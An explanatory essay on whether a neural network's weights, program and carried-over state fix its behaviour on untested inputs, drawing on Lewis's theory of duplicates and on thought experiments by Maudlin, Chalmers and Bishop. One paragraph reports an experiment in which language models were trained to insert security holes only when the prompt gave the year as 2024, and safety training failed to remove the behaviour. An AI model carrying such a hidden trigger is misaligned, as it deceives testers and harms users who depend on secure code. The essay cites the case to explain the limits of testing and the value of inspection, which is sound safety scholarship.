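# Whether a neural network's counterfactual behaviour is fixed by its internal weights and activations

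## The question and the argument for yes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. A computer evaluates it in stages by multiplying, adding and comparing numbers. Chatbots, image recognisers and programs that predict how proteins fold all use neural networks. Any one network receives only a small share of its possible inputs, and people who rely on it often want to know what it would do with the rest.

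Suppose two networks are identical inside, in every number and every step of computation. Must they respond alike to every possible input, including inputs that neither will ever get? Philosophers have long argued over a closely related question, whether two internally identical glasses must be equally fragile even if nobody ever strikes either one. A short argument with four premises leads to the conclusion that the networks must respond alike.

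### What a neural network computes

Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* defines weights as the numerical parameters that set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next unless somebody trains the network further.

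To run a neural network, a computer needs the weights and instructions for combining them with the input. The instructions specify which numbers to multiply and which to add, what function to apply to the sum, the order of these operations, and how many digits to use. The weights and instructions together are the program. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing a particular input, and they generally change when the input does.

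A network with two neurons is enough to see the parts at work:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x − 10)
- y = h1 − w·h2

Here x is the input, y is the output, and h1 and h2 are the activations of the two neurons. ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the second neuron stays at 0 until the input passes 10. The weights are the multipliers and the added constants, including the constant −10, called a bias, and w, which can stand for any number training produced. Most of the multipliers are 1, so they are not written. The program specifies the rest: two neurons side by side, ReLU on each, a subtraction at the end, and a rounding method for when a real machine does the calculation.

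A forward pass is one computation of a network's output from an input. When x = 5, the first neuron gives h1 = ReLU(5) = 5 and the second gives h2 = ReLU(5 − 10) = ReLU(−5) = 0. The output is y = 5 − w·0 = 5 for any value of w.

A language model works in the same way on a far larger scale. It turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of neurons, and ends with a score for each possible next piece of text. Some systems, unlike the two-neuron network, also store activations or other data from earlier inputs and use them on later ones. A network's internal state consists of its weights, its program and any such stored data.

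### Inputs that a network does not receive

Suppose someone runs the small network once, on x = 5, and then deletes it. The number 15 is a counterfactual input, meaning one the network could have been given but wasn't. What the network would have done with 15 is part of its counterfactual behaviour, and in this case anyone can work it out. The first neuron would have given 15 and the second 5, so the network would have output 15 − 5w.

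Changing the input is different from overwriting an activation inside the network. Someone could leave the input at 5, let the first neuron compute its 5 as before, and replace the second neuron's 0 with a 3. The output would then be 5 − 3w. No input produces this pair of activations, because the second neuron rises above 0 only when x is more than 10, and then the first neuron is above 10 too.

Researchers routinely interfere like this. In activation steering, described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they add a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, to try to push the output towards some concept. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) remark in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers often judge their understanding of a model by how well they predict the effects of such interventions, and only rarely by how well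 they predict its outputs on unseen inputs. Counterfactual behaviour is what the network would do if it received a different input and nobody tampered with its internals.

### Fixing and predicting

A fixes B when B cannot differ unless A differs. Philosophers call this relation supervenience and say that B supervenes on A. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* quotes a short version from the philosopher David Lewis: "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort".

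The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), is a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy has to match the original in size, weight and the arrangement of colours on the canvas, because the molecules fix all of these. The molecules do not fix a painting's price or who painted it, so the copy can differ from the original in both respects.

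The relation can hold in one direction without holding in the other. In the two-neuron network, the weights, the program and the input together fix the output, but the output does not fix the input, since x = −1 and x = −2 both give y = 0.

The word "can" in the definition can also be read in a stronger or weaker sense. Sometimes logic or mathematics rules the difference out, and sometimes only the laws of nature do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physical law that ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity. Under that law, no two metals differ in one without differing in the other, but there may be no contradiction in a world with different laws. For a network on paper, mathematics rules the difference out, because the same function applied to the same number gives the same result. A network running on a chip is a physical object, so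 its behaviour also depends on the laws of physics.

The definition doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so A can fix B even if no one can work out B from A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as being in this position. They treat a network as a deterministic function. Researchers know its weights and layout exactly and can compute its output for any given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will. They think it is still not obvious how to use such low-level knowledge to predict and control what the whole system does.

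Anyone with a copy of a network can run it to see what it does on a single input, but people usually want to know about a whole range of inputs, for instance whether any input would make a model give out dangerous instructions. For the two-neuron network, a little algebra covers the whole range. The output is 0 when the input x is at most 0, x when x is between 0 and 10, and x − w(x − 10) when x is above 10. Nobody has a summary like that for a model with billions of weights. After the sections that test the argument for yes, the two sections on prediction explain why such a summary is so hard to get and how well researchers manage without one.

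### Why anyone asks

Developers mostly learn about their models by testing them, and tests cover few of the possible inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the behavioural study of a model as the study of its outputs on a finite test set. Such tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because the test set may not include the input that would bring it out.

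The experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates how much a test can leave undetermined. They trained 270 small transformers (the networks behind most language models) to accept or reject rows of brackets. A row had at most 40 brackets, which allows about 2.2 trillion rows, and the training set held one million examples. Two rules fitted all of these examples. One accepts a row if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The other also requires every closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it matches. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new rows similar to the training examples.

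The researchers then tested the networks on rows where the two rules disagree, the shortest of which is ")(". One group of networks accepted nearly all of these rows and another rejected most. A small third group decided by the first bracket alone, although it had not done so on familiar rows. This shows that behaviour on tested inputs does not fix behaviour on untested ones, even when test scores are almost perfect. Because the networks had different weights, the result leaves open whether networks with identical internals must behave alike.

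Developers can also meet this problem in models trained to misbehave. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not stop the models from inserting the holes. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have missed this behaviour.

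Interpretability researchers try to find out what networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. The work is appealing partly because it might tell us something about how networks would behave on inputs nobody has tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists predicting behaviour in new situations among the field's aims, arguing that no finite set of tests can fully capture that behaviour. Activations exist only once a network has run on some input, so methods that read them can miss a hidden behaviour unless someone already knows which input triggers it. *Weight Oracles* (2026) stresses this limitation in its case for reading the weights directly.

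The need for inspection has grown because what models write may be becoming a poorer guide to how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which for years aimed at a full account of network mechanisms, has moved much of its effort to safety work that could bring benefits within about 18 months. Researchers disagree about how much inspection can reveal. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete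 picture.

Inspecting a network's weights and activations can tell us how it would respond to untested inputs only if they determine its responses. If two networks could have identical weights and activations but respond differently to some input, even a perfect inspection of one would not reveal its response to that input.

### The argument

The argument for yes is that two networks with the same weights and activations cannot differ in how they would respond to other inputs. It relies on the idea of a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. Fragility is the usual example. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even while it sits untouched on a shelf.

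1. The two networks are the same in everything internal that bears on their output.
2. Things that are the same internally, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions.
3. A thing's dispositions settle what it would do on a given input.
4. To behave alike is to give the same output to the same input.

So the two networks behave alike on every possible input.

The networks match inside (premise 1), so they have the same dispositions (premise 2). These dispositions settle what each network would do with any given input (premise 3), so both would give the same output for it. Behaving alike means giving the same output (premise 4), so the networks behave alike on every input. Suppose, for example, that one copy of the two-neuron network only ever receives 5 and an exact copy only ever receives 15. The second copy's output, 15 − 5w, is also what the first would have given for 15.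 A developer who tests one copy of a model and sends out thousands of others relies on the same inference.

Premise 1 requires more than matching weights. It also covers the program and any activations or memory carried over from earlier inputs. The section on what activations, weights and the program each settle explains which of these have to match, and the section on real machines discusses computers that run the same weights but produce different outputs.

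Premise 2 comes from Lewis (1997), *Finkish Dispositions*. Lewis assumes that if two things are intrinsic duplicates (alike in every property that depends only on the thing itself) and are subject to the same laws of nature, they have the same dispositions. Two glasses identical down to the last detail, for example, would be equally fragile wherever they were. The next section explains what Lewis means by a duplicate, and the section on whether some dispositions depend on surroundings covers the objections to his principle.

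Premise 3 is true by definition if we accept what Lewis calls the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, which he rejects. On this analysis, something is disposed at a certain time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it were to undergo s at that time. A list of a thing's dispositions would then just be a list of what it would do. The section on dispositions and interference covers Lewis's objections, which concern things that intervene between stimulus and response.

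Premise 4 counts only the output as behaviour. Two networks might both output the number 5, one to a thermostat and the other to a drug pump, and someone could fairly deny that they had done the same thing. The section on whether the same output counts as the same behaviour addresses this objection.

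## Lewis on duplicates and on intrinsic and extrinsic properties

Premise 2 concerns things that are the same internally. Philosophers make that idea precise by dividing properties into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with the example of mass and weight (meaning the pull of gravity on a body, not a network's weights). Mass is intrinsic, since people have it purely because of how they are, and weight is extrinsic, since they have it because of how they interact with the world. An astronaut on the Moon has the same mass as on Earth but weighs about a sixth as much.

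Lewis (1983), in *Extrinsic Properties*, lists shape, charge and internal structure as intrinsic properties. Being a brother, being in debt and being within three miles of Carfax, a crossroads in Oxford, are at least partly extrinsic. A man abroad can become a brother without hearing of the birth. In *Naturalness, Intrinsicality, and Duplication*, Sider (1993) gives the example of his brother Mike's haircut. Mike lost the property of having long hair and Sider lost the property of having a long-haired brother, but only Mike changed.

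Duplicates are things that share all their intrinsic properties. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, explains the idea with copying machines. A perfect machine would produce a sheet that matched the original in size, shape, ink and temperature, down to the arrangement of its electrons and quarks. The two sheets would still lie in different places and might belong to different people. This suggests that a property is extrinsic if one of two perfect copies could have it while the other lacked it.

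### The definitions of 1983 and 1986

The test is circular as a definition, because duplicates are things with the same intrinsic properties, and intrinsic properties are those that never differ between duplicates. Lewis thought it would be absurd to give up both notions as unintelligible. He thought taking one as basic would be acceptable but disappointing, and he hoped to define one using an idea from outside the circle.

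In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* he uses the idea of a natural property. Lewis counts every class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class, so there is a property that belongs only to the Eiffel Tower and all left shoes. A few properties are different, because things that share them really do resemble each other. Lewis calls an elite group of these perfectly natural. Physics aims to list them, and the mass and charge of particles are likely members. His account then has two steps:

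1. Two things are duplicates if and only if they have exactly the same perfectly natural properties.
2. A property is intrinsic if and only if it never differs between duplicates, actual or merely possible.

The second step has to cover merely possible things as well as actual ones. Otherwise, being a popular man with a mass of 500 kg would count as intrinsic, because presumably no such man exists and so no two actual duplicates differ in this property. Yet popularity plainly depends on other people. Possible duplicates may also be subject to different laws of nature. Sider imagines a duplicate of a red ball in a world where light behaves differently, so that the duplicate scatters the light that blue things scatter here. This is why premise 2 includes the words "under the same laws of nature".

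Lewis chose not to define duplicates as things with the same arrangement of electrons and quarks, because physics might have been different, and things in a world without electrons could still be duplicates. People can also understand what a perfect copy is without knowing any physics.

In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis added the condition that the parts of duplicates can be matched so that matching parts have the same perfectly natural properties and stand in the same perfectly natural relations. Marshall, in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness*, shows why this matters with two pairs of electrons. The electrons in one pair are a metre apart, and those in the other are two metres apart. If only simple properties such as charge are perfectly natural, the two pairs are duplicates on the 1983 account but not on the 1986 account, because the distances differ.

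Arrangement matters in neural networks too, so two networks match internally only if they have the same numbers in the same places. For example, moving the −10 in the two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 10), from the second neuron to the first gives y = ReLU(x − 10) − w·ReLU(x), which contains the same numbers. But if w = 2 and x = 5, the original network outputs 5 and the new one outputs −10.

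Marshall argues that the 1983 account is still circular. Lewis explains perfectly natural properties using David Armstrong's theory of universals, in which things resemble each other because they literally have something in common. Armstrong allowed some universals to be extrinsic. Lewis had to leave those out, as he acknowledges, so we must already know which properties are intrinsic to know which are perfectly natural.

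Marshall thinks the 1986 account escapes this objection if "perfectly natural" means "simple". A property that depended on a thing's relations to other things could be analysed in terms of those relations, so it would not be simple. Critics can still reply that the notion of a simple property is obscure. The account also fails if some properties can be analysed for ever without reaching simple ones.

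### Lonely and accompanied objects

Rae Langton and Lewis took a different approach in *Defining 'Intrinsic'* (1998), starting from a proposal by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. A thing is lonely if no other contingent object exists alongside it, and accompanied if one does. A contingent object is one that might not have existed, so numbers do not count as company. A thing's own parts do not count either. Kim's proposal, as Lewis reads it, was that the intrinsic properties are those a lonely thing could have. A lonely thing could be round, for example, but could not be a brother. Lewis had already pointed out in 1983 that loneliness itself is a counterexample, because a lonely thing has it but an accompanied duplicate does not.

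Langton and Lewis therefore ask for more. A property is independent of accompaniment if all four of these cases are possible:

1. A lonely thing has it.
2. A lonely thing lacks it.
3. An accompanied thing has it.
4. An accompanied thing lacks it.

Being a cube passes the test, and loneliness fails because no lonely thing can lack it. But some extrinsic properties also pass, such as being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube. A lonely cube and an accompanied ball have this property, while a lonely ball and an accompanied cube lack it. It is extrinsic because a lonely cube would lose it if a second object came into existence far away.

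Langton and Lewis deal with such cases by excluding disjunctive properties. A property is disjunctive if one can express it by joining natural properties with "or" but it is much less natural than they are. A basic intrinsic property is one that is independent of accompaniment and is neither disjunctive nor the negation of a disjunctive property. Two things are duplicates if they have the same basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if it never differs between duplicates.

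Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons object that the property of *being such that there is a cube* meets all four conditions and does not look disjunctive. Yet it is extrinsic, because a ball has it whenever a cube exists elsewhere. Langton and Lewis (2001), in *Marshall and Parsons on 'Intrinsic'*, reply that the property is disjunctive, because having it means being either a cube or a non-cube accompanied by a cube. They judge this combination less natural than either half.

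Marshall is not persuaded. He argues that if naturalness is simplicity, a property with a shorter definition is more natural, and "there is a cube" has a shorter definition than "there is a cube other than this thing". He also offers a harder case, the property of having a part one metre away from something. A thing can have this property because two of its own parts are one metre apart or because one of its parts is one metre from an outside object.

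Lewis revised the definition in *Redefining 'Intrinsic'* (2001). He found several of the alleged counterexamples unconvincing, but he raised the standard for counting as non-disjunctive so that less would depend on disputed comparisons of naturalness. Brian Weatherson instead placed conditions on the whole set of intrinsic properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one condition is that if two intrinsic properties could each be had by something, there could be a world where one object has the first and all its neighbours have the second. This excludes the property of being such that there is a cube, since an object cannot have it while its neighbours lack it. The property of having a part one metre away from something still seems to pass.

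Defining "intrinsic" without naturalness would avoid these disputes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that this cannot be done, given common assumptions about properties and possibility. Being an electron is intrinsic, and being either an accompanied electron or a lonely positron is extrinsic. Both properties have the same pattern of instances across possible things and worlds, so no definition that uses only logic, sets, parts and possibility can separate them.

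### Which difficulties matter for networks

Lewis's definitions also count any property that everything must have as intrinsic. If numbers exist necessarily, for example, then everything has the property of being such that there is a number. Duplicates never differ in this property, so it counts as intrinsic. This seems wrong to many philosophers, because the property seems to be about numbers and not about the thing that has it. Some defenders of Lewis accept the result. Marshall suggests counting a property as intrinsic only if it can be analysed in the right way in terms of perfectly natural properties. The dispute doesn't matter for networks, because a property that everything has cannot explain why two matching networks respond differently.

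The circularity and the arguments about cubes matter little here either. Philosophers want a definition that covers every possible object, including objects with unfamiliar physics. People can compare two networks' weights, programs and stored data without a theory of natural properties.

It does matter whether being a particular thing counts as intrinsic. Some philosophers say that being Obama is intrinsic, because Obama has this property in virtue of how he is. On Lewis's definitions it is extrinsic, because a perfect copy of Obama would not be Obama. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sider's point that claims about supervenience usually need Lewis's notion. If being a particular thing were intrinsic, no two things could share all their intrinsic properties, and a claim about things that do, such as Premise 2, would be true only because there are no such things.

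Sider also observes that a large part of a rock is not a rock, but a perfect copy of that part, lying on its own, would be one. Being a rock is therefore extrinsic, though it seems intrinsic. Similarly, the first 30 layers of a 40-layer network are only part of a network, but an exact copy of them could run by itself as a smaller one. So whether people call something a network can depend on its surroundings even when its weights and activations do not.

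### Duplicates and indiscernibles

Lewis contrasts duplicates with indiscernibles, which match extrinsically as well as intrinsically. Two perfect copies of a page in different drawers are duplicates but not indiscernibles. The standard example of indiscernibles is a pair of exactly similar iron balls, a metre apart in an otherwise empty universe. Each ball is a metre from a ball just like itself, and there is nothing else that could be nearer to one than the other. In the passage about copying machines, Lewis uses "indiscernible" more loosely, for the duplicates themselves.

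The phrase "extrinsic duplicates" is harder to interpret. If it means things that share all their extrinsic properties but differ inside, there can be none, given Lewis's generous view of what counts as a property. Suppose that one thing is square, another is not, and both have company. Only the first has the property of being square and accompanied, which is extrinsic because nothing lonely could have it. If both things are lonely, only the first has the property of being square and lonely, which is also extrinsic. Things that share all their extrinsic properties therefore share their intrinsic properties too, so they are indiscernible.

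The phrase is useful when the speaker has particular extrinsic properties in mind. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, the old and new models may have the same web address, price and users but differ in every weight.

The argument that internal weights and activations fix a network's counterfactual behaviour needs only a principle about duplicates. Receiving a particular input is extrinsic, so a copy of the network that is about to receive the input 5 and a copy that is about to receive 15 are duplicates but not indiscernibles. A principle about indiscernibles would not cover such pairs, which are the ones that matter to the argument.

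The two copies have to match before their inputs arrive, because once they start computing, their activations differ and they are no longer duplicates. Sider treats change in general this way. A sponge ball with a finger pressing into it is not a duplicate of the same ball a minute earlier, because its shape has changed. A chatbot that has stored half a conversation likewise differs internally from the same chatbot at the start.

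### What kind of object a network is

People use "network" for a mathematical function, a file of numbers or a running machine, and what counts as a perfect copy depends on which they mean.

A network differs from the function it computes, which only pairs inputs with outputs and has no weights. The network y = ReLU(x) − (w/2)·ReLU(2x − 20) has different weights from the two-neuron network but computes the same function, because doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. A function also doesn't respond to anything, since its value at 15 is 15 − 5w whether or not anybody computes it. If networks were functions, identical networks would give the same outputs by definition, and the argument would have nothing to prove.

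A file is a sequence of digits that stays the same on every device that stores it. Each stored copy, however, is a physical object. A hard disk holds the digits as magnetised spots, and a flash drive holds them as electric charge in tiny cells. These two copies can contain exactly the same weights but differ in shape, material and almost every other physical property, so they are not duplicates in Lewis's sense.

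Two flash drives from the same production line would not be duplicates either. A cell represents the same digit as long as its charge stays within a certain range, so the number of electrons can vary without changing the digit. Sider thinks it likely that no two macroscopic objects are duplicates, since even the best-made marbles will differ by a few stray atoms.

Of a function, a stored file and a running machine, only the machine takes inputs and produces outputs. It is also the hardest to duplicate, because the copy would have to match its chips, currents and changing temperature. Lewis's principle, read strictly, probably never applies to two real computers, since it requires exact duplicates.

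Premise 1 requires the networks to match only in what affects their output. A stray atom normally doesn't affect it, because engineers design digital hardware to give the same digits despite small physical differences. But Lewis's assumption is about perfect duplicates. Applying it to two machines that match only in their weights, program and stored data requires the further assumption that nothing else inside the machines affects the output. Only evidence about real machines can show whether that is true.

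### Sorting a network's properties

We can classify most properties of a network as intrinsic or extrinsic by asking whether exact copies could differ in them, without settling the definition of "intrinsic". The table leaves out dispositions, whose classification is disputed.

| Property | Kind | Could exact copies differ in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Having seven billion weights | Intrinsic | No |
| Having been trained on certain data | Extrinsic | Yes, if one of them came about in another way |
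| Being the most downloaded model | Extrinsic | Yes, the same file under another name might attract nobody |
| Being the largest model | Extrinsic | Yes, if they belong to different possible worlds and only one has a larger rival |
| Being connected to the internet | Extrinsic | Yes, someone can unplug one and not the other |

Being the largest model, like Lewis's example of being the fattest pig, depends partly on a thing's own size and partly on what else exists. A model alone in the universe would automatically be the largest.

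A network's training data is extrinsic to it, even though training produces the weights. The dented shape of Sider's sponge ball is intrinsic, but having a finger pressing on it is extrinsic, since a ball could have that shape with nothing touching it. Similarly, weights that allow a network to recite a poem are intrinsic, but having got them from the poem is extrinsic, since a random number generator could in principle produce the same weights. If duplicates do respond alike, a network's training can affect its later behaviour only through what it left inside the network.

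Whether an internet connection is extrinsic depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model by itself has no connection, and other software has to fetch web pages for it. If that software counts as part of the system, having it is intrinsic to the system, but the web pages are still outside. Two exact copies of such a system could answer the same question differently because a web page changed between their searches. The page is part of what each copy receives, so these duplicates would be responding to different inputs.

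## What activations, weights and the program each settle

Under Premise 1, two networks are the same in everything internal that affects their output. Checking this requires knowing what to compare, and the two-neuron network is small enough that we can find out by trial. Its formulas are h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 10) and y = h1 − w·h2. If changing one thing while keeping everything else the same alters some output, that thing must be included in the comparison.

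### Activations alone and weights alone

Two versions of the network, one with w = 0 and one with w = 6, have the same activations and the same output when x is 10 or less, because the second neuron gives 0 and w has no effect. Recording every activation on a million inputs below 10 would show no difference between the two versions. When x = 12, the neurons give 12 and 2 in both versions, but the first version outputs 12 − 0·2 = 12 and the second outputs 12 − 6·2 = 0.

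Recording the two neurons on more inputs would not help. Both versions have the same h1 and h2 at every input, because w enters the calculation after them. A record that included y for every input would settle the network's counterfactual behaviour, but only because it would already list all of that behaviour.

Now keep w = 6 and change the program, replacing ReLU with a function that leaves numbers unchanged. When x = 5, the second neuron gives −5 instead of 0, so the output rises from 5 to 5 − 6·(−5) = 35.

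| Input | w = 0, with ReLU | w = 6, with ReLU | w = 6, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | −40 | −40 |

The two versions with w = 6 give the same output for inputs of 10 or more, because ReLU changes only negative numbers. They give different outputs for all inputs below 10, so the same weights can produce different outputs under different programs.

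### Weights and program together

Two networks with the same weights and the same program give the same output for every input if they calculate exactly, use no random numbers and carry nothing over from earlier inputs.

To prove this, we treat the program as a finite list of steps. Each step applies a particular function to numbers taken from the input, the weights or the results of earlier steps. We give both networks the same input.

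1. The first step can use only the input and the weights. These are the same in both networks, so its result is the same.
2. If every step before a certain one has had the same result in both networks, that step applies the same function to the same numbers, and its result is the same too.
3. Going through the list in this way, every result matches, including the last one, which is the output.

The proof holds for any input to the networks, including inputs that nobody ever supplies. The output is y = F(P, W, x), where P is the program, W the weights and x the input.

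The activations are intermediate results, so they match as well. Fresh activations, the ones a network computes for its current input, therefore add nothing to the list. Someone who knows the weights, the program and the input 12 can work out that h1 = 12 and h2 = 2. Being told these numbers saves some arithmetic but rules out no further outputs.

It also follows that if two networks give different outputs for the same input, their weights or programs differ, or one of the other conditions has failed. Real chips round numbers, so they fail the exact arithmetic condition, and the next section covers the consequences. Many systems fail the other two conditions by design.

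### Random draws and stored activations

The software running a language model usually turns the model's scores for the next piece of text into probabilities and draws one piece at random. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. The software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and print "yes" if it is below 0.7. Two exact copies can answer the same question differently if one draws 0.5 and the other 0.9. Each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw can lead to two quite different replies.

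The proof applies again if we count u as part of the network's input. Most software calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and copies with the same seed and method make the same draws. In that case the seed, or the point the calculation has reached, belongs to the internal state. If the numbers come from physical noise, the weights and program fix only the probabilities. Both copies would still say "yes" with probability 0.7, and one could reasonably call that the same behaviour.

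Recurrent networks feed some of their activations from one input into the processing of the next. The two-neuron network becomes recurrent if we let m be the value of h1 after the previous input, or 0 at the start, and add it to x:

- h1 = ReLU(x + m)
- h2 = ReLU(x + m − 10)
- y = h1 − w·h2

With w = 6, a fresh copy that receives 7 has h1 = 7 and h2 = 0, so it outputs 7. A copy that has already processed 5 has m = 5, so when it receives 7, h1 is 12, h2 is 2 and the output is 0. The copies have the same weights and program, but their outputs differ because the second copy retains an activation from an earlier input. With m on the list, the proof still works, because the first step can use m. The steps also fix the next value of m, so two copies that start with the same m and receive the same inputs in the same order will always give the same outputs.

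Chatbot software commonly gives the model the whole conversation each time the user writes, and saves work by keeping the activations already computed for the earlier text. If the input is defined as the whole conversation, these stored activations add no information, because the model would compute the same numbers again from the text. If the input is only the latest message, the stored activations are part of the internal state. Either definition works as long as the comparison includes both the input and the internal state in full. But if someone altered the stored activations so that they no longer matched the text, they would have to count as internal state under either definition.

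Premise 1 therefore needs the same weights, the same program and the same carried-over state, including the state of any random number generator.

### Parts that do nothing during a run

When x = 5, the network multiplies w by 0, so w contributes nothing to the output, but it greatly affects what the network would output when x = 12. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) takes this to an extreme with two imaginary machines, Klara and Olympia. Maudlin asks whether running a program could make something conscious, but the construction also makes a point about counterfactual behaviour that doesn't depend on that question.

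Klara is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes symbols on a tape. A table lists what it does for each combination of its state and the symbol it reads. Maudlin imagines Klara as clockwork, with a row of water troughs for a tape, where full and empty troughs stand for the two symbols. From a given starting pattern, Klara visits some of the troughs in a certain order, filling or emptying them as the table requires.

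Olympia does the same job on that pattern with very little physical activity, although she contains far more machinery than Klara. Maudlin builds her in stages:

1. Put the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara visits one twice, place a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same symbol.
2. Build an arm that travels along the row once, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm takes no notice of what the troughs contain, so it would make the same movements over any other pattern.
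3. Attach a float to each trough, set at the water level that Klara would find there. The float moves only if the level is different when the arm arrives.
4. Beside each trough, place a full copy of Klara, frozen in the state that Klara would be in at that step. A block of wood holds its gears still, and a chain connects the block to the float.

If a trough contains the wrong symbol, its float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara starts and takes over, and another chain stops the arm. So Olympia would do what Klara would do on any pattern. On the original pattern, though, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

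Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the frozen gears of each copy, so that it touches nothing. Olympia still runs exactly as before on the original pattern. On a different pattern, a float would still release its block, but the metal would jam the gears and the copy could not take over. In another version, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. Nothing in the run shows when they become this weak, but from then on Olympia would no longer respond properly to a different pattern.

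Maudlin argues that two systems can differ in what they would do without differing in what is happening inside them at the time. He uses an example from Kevin Kelly, a pinball table where a ball launched in the same way always takes the same path. Removing pins that the ball never comes near leaves its path and collisions unchanged. A ball launched differently might have hit those pins, so the table's counterfactual behaviour has changed. Maudlin concludes that counterfactuals depend on a system's whole physical state.

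A thought experiment by Arnold Zuboff, which Maudlin also discusses, is closer to neural networks. Zuboff imagines cutting the connections between the neurons of a brain and fitting each neuron with a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. The firing pattern stays the same, but neuron B, which would previously have stayed silent if neuron A had, would now fire regardless. Likewise, a device that displayed 5, 0 and 5 for every input would reproduce the activations and output of the two-neuron network for x = 5, but would be wrong for most other inputs.

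These machines are counterexamples to the claim that activity fixes counterfactual behaviour. They don't undermine the argument that weights and activations together fix it, because the machines in each pair differ internally. One Olympia has extra pieces of metal that the other lacks, and a weakened chain differs from a sound one even before anybody pulls it.

### Whether idle parts belong to the program

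Premise 1 requires Olympia to run the same program with the metal in place as without it. Philosophers disagree about whether Olympia does, partly because they disagree about what running a program involves.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that unused parts do count. He is replying to Hilary Putnam, who argued that a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. One such program alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 a rock passes through seven different physical conditions, one each minute. If we call the first, third, fifth and seventh of these A and the others B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the program requires.

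Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches only one run of the program. The program may also have a rule that state C leads to state D, where C does not occur in that run. A machine that runs the program must be one that would go to D if it were in C, however it got there. A machine that never enters C cannot break this rule, but that is not enough for it to be running the program. Putnam's account of the rock includes nothing that corresponds to C.

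Chalmers finds that even this stronger requirement is easy to meet for programs without input. An object with a clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet it, because the different dial settings can stand for the states that the run leaves out. Input makes the requirement much harder to meet, because the same state can then lead to several others. By this standard, Olympia runs Klara's program when her copies of Klara are free to start, but not when the metal would jam them.

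Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that once the input is known, the branches disappear. His example is a wheel described by Alan Turing that clicks through three positions unless a brake holds it. The table for this wheel has branches because each position can lead to itself or to the next one. But if the brake is off throughout, the wheel can only go round, and if the brake is on throughout, it can only stay put.

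Bishop applies this to a robot that looks at a red square and reports its colour. He deletes the branches of the robot's program that it does not take while looking at the square, one by one, until only one path is left. The robot goes through the same states and gives the same reports after each deletion, and Bishop finds it implausible that deleting an unused path could change its experience.

His premise is correct for the run itself, since no deletion alters a state or an output while the red square stays in view. But if someone swapped the square for a blue one, the first robot might report "blue", while the last would still go through the states for red. The deletions therefore change counterfactual behaviour, whether or not they affect experience.

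Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, takes a position between the two. On his account, a system can run a program on some possible inputs and not on others, and it needs no extra structure for inputs outside that range. Olympia's bare arm could then count as running Klara's program on the one pattern it suits. Likewise, the networks with w = 0 and w = 6 would carry out the same computation for inputs up to 10. This seems a natural way to describe a single run, but premise 1 of the argument for yes requires a match on every input, so partial matches do not satisfy it.

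Much of the dispute depends on a distinction that *Conscious Computations* uses against Maudlin, between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. An algorithm covers all inputs, including those that never occur, while a single computation uses only some of the algorithm's steps. The word "program" in premise 1 has to mean the whole algorithm.

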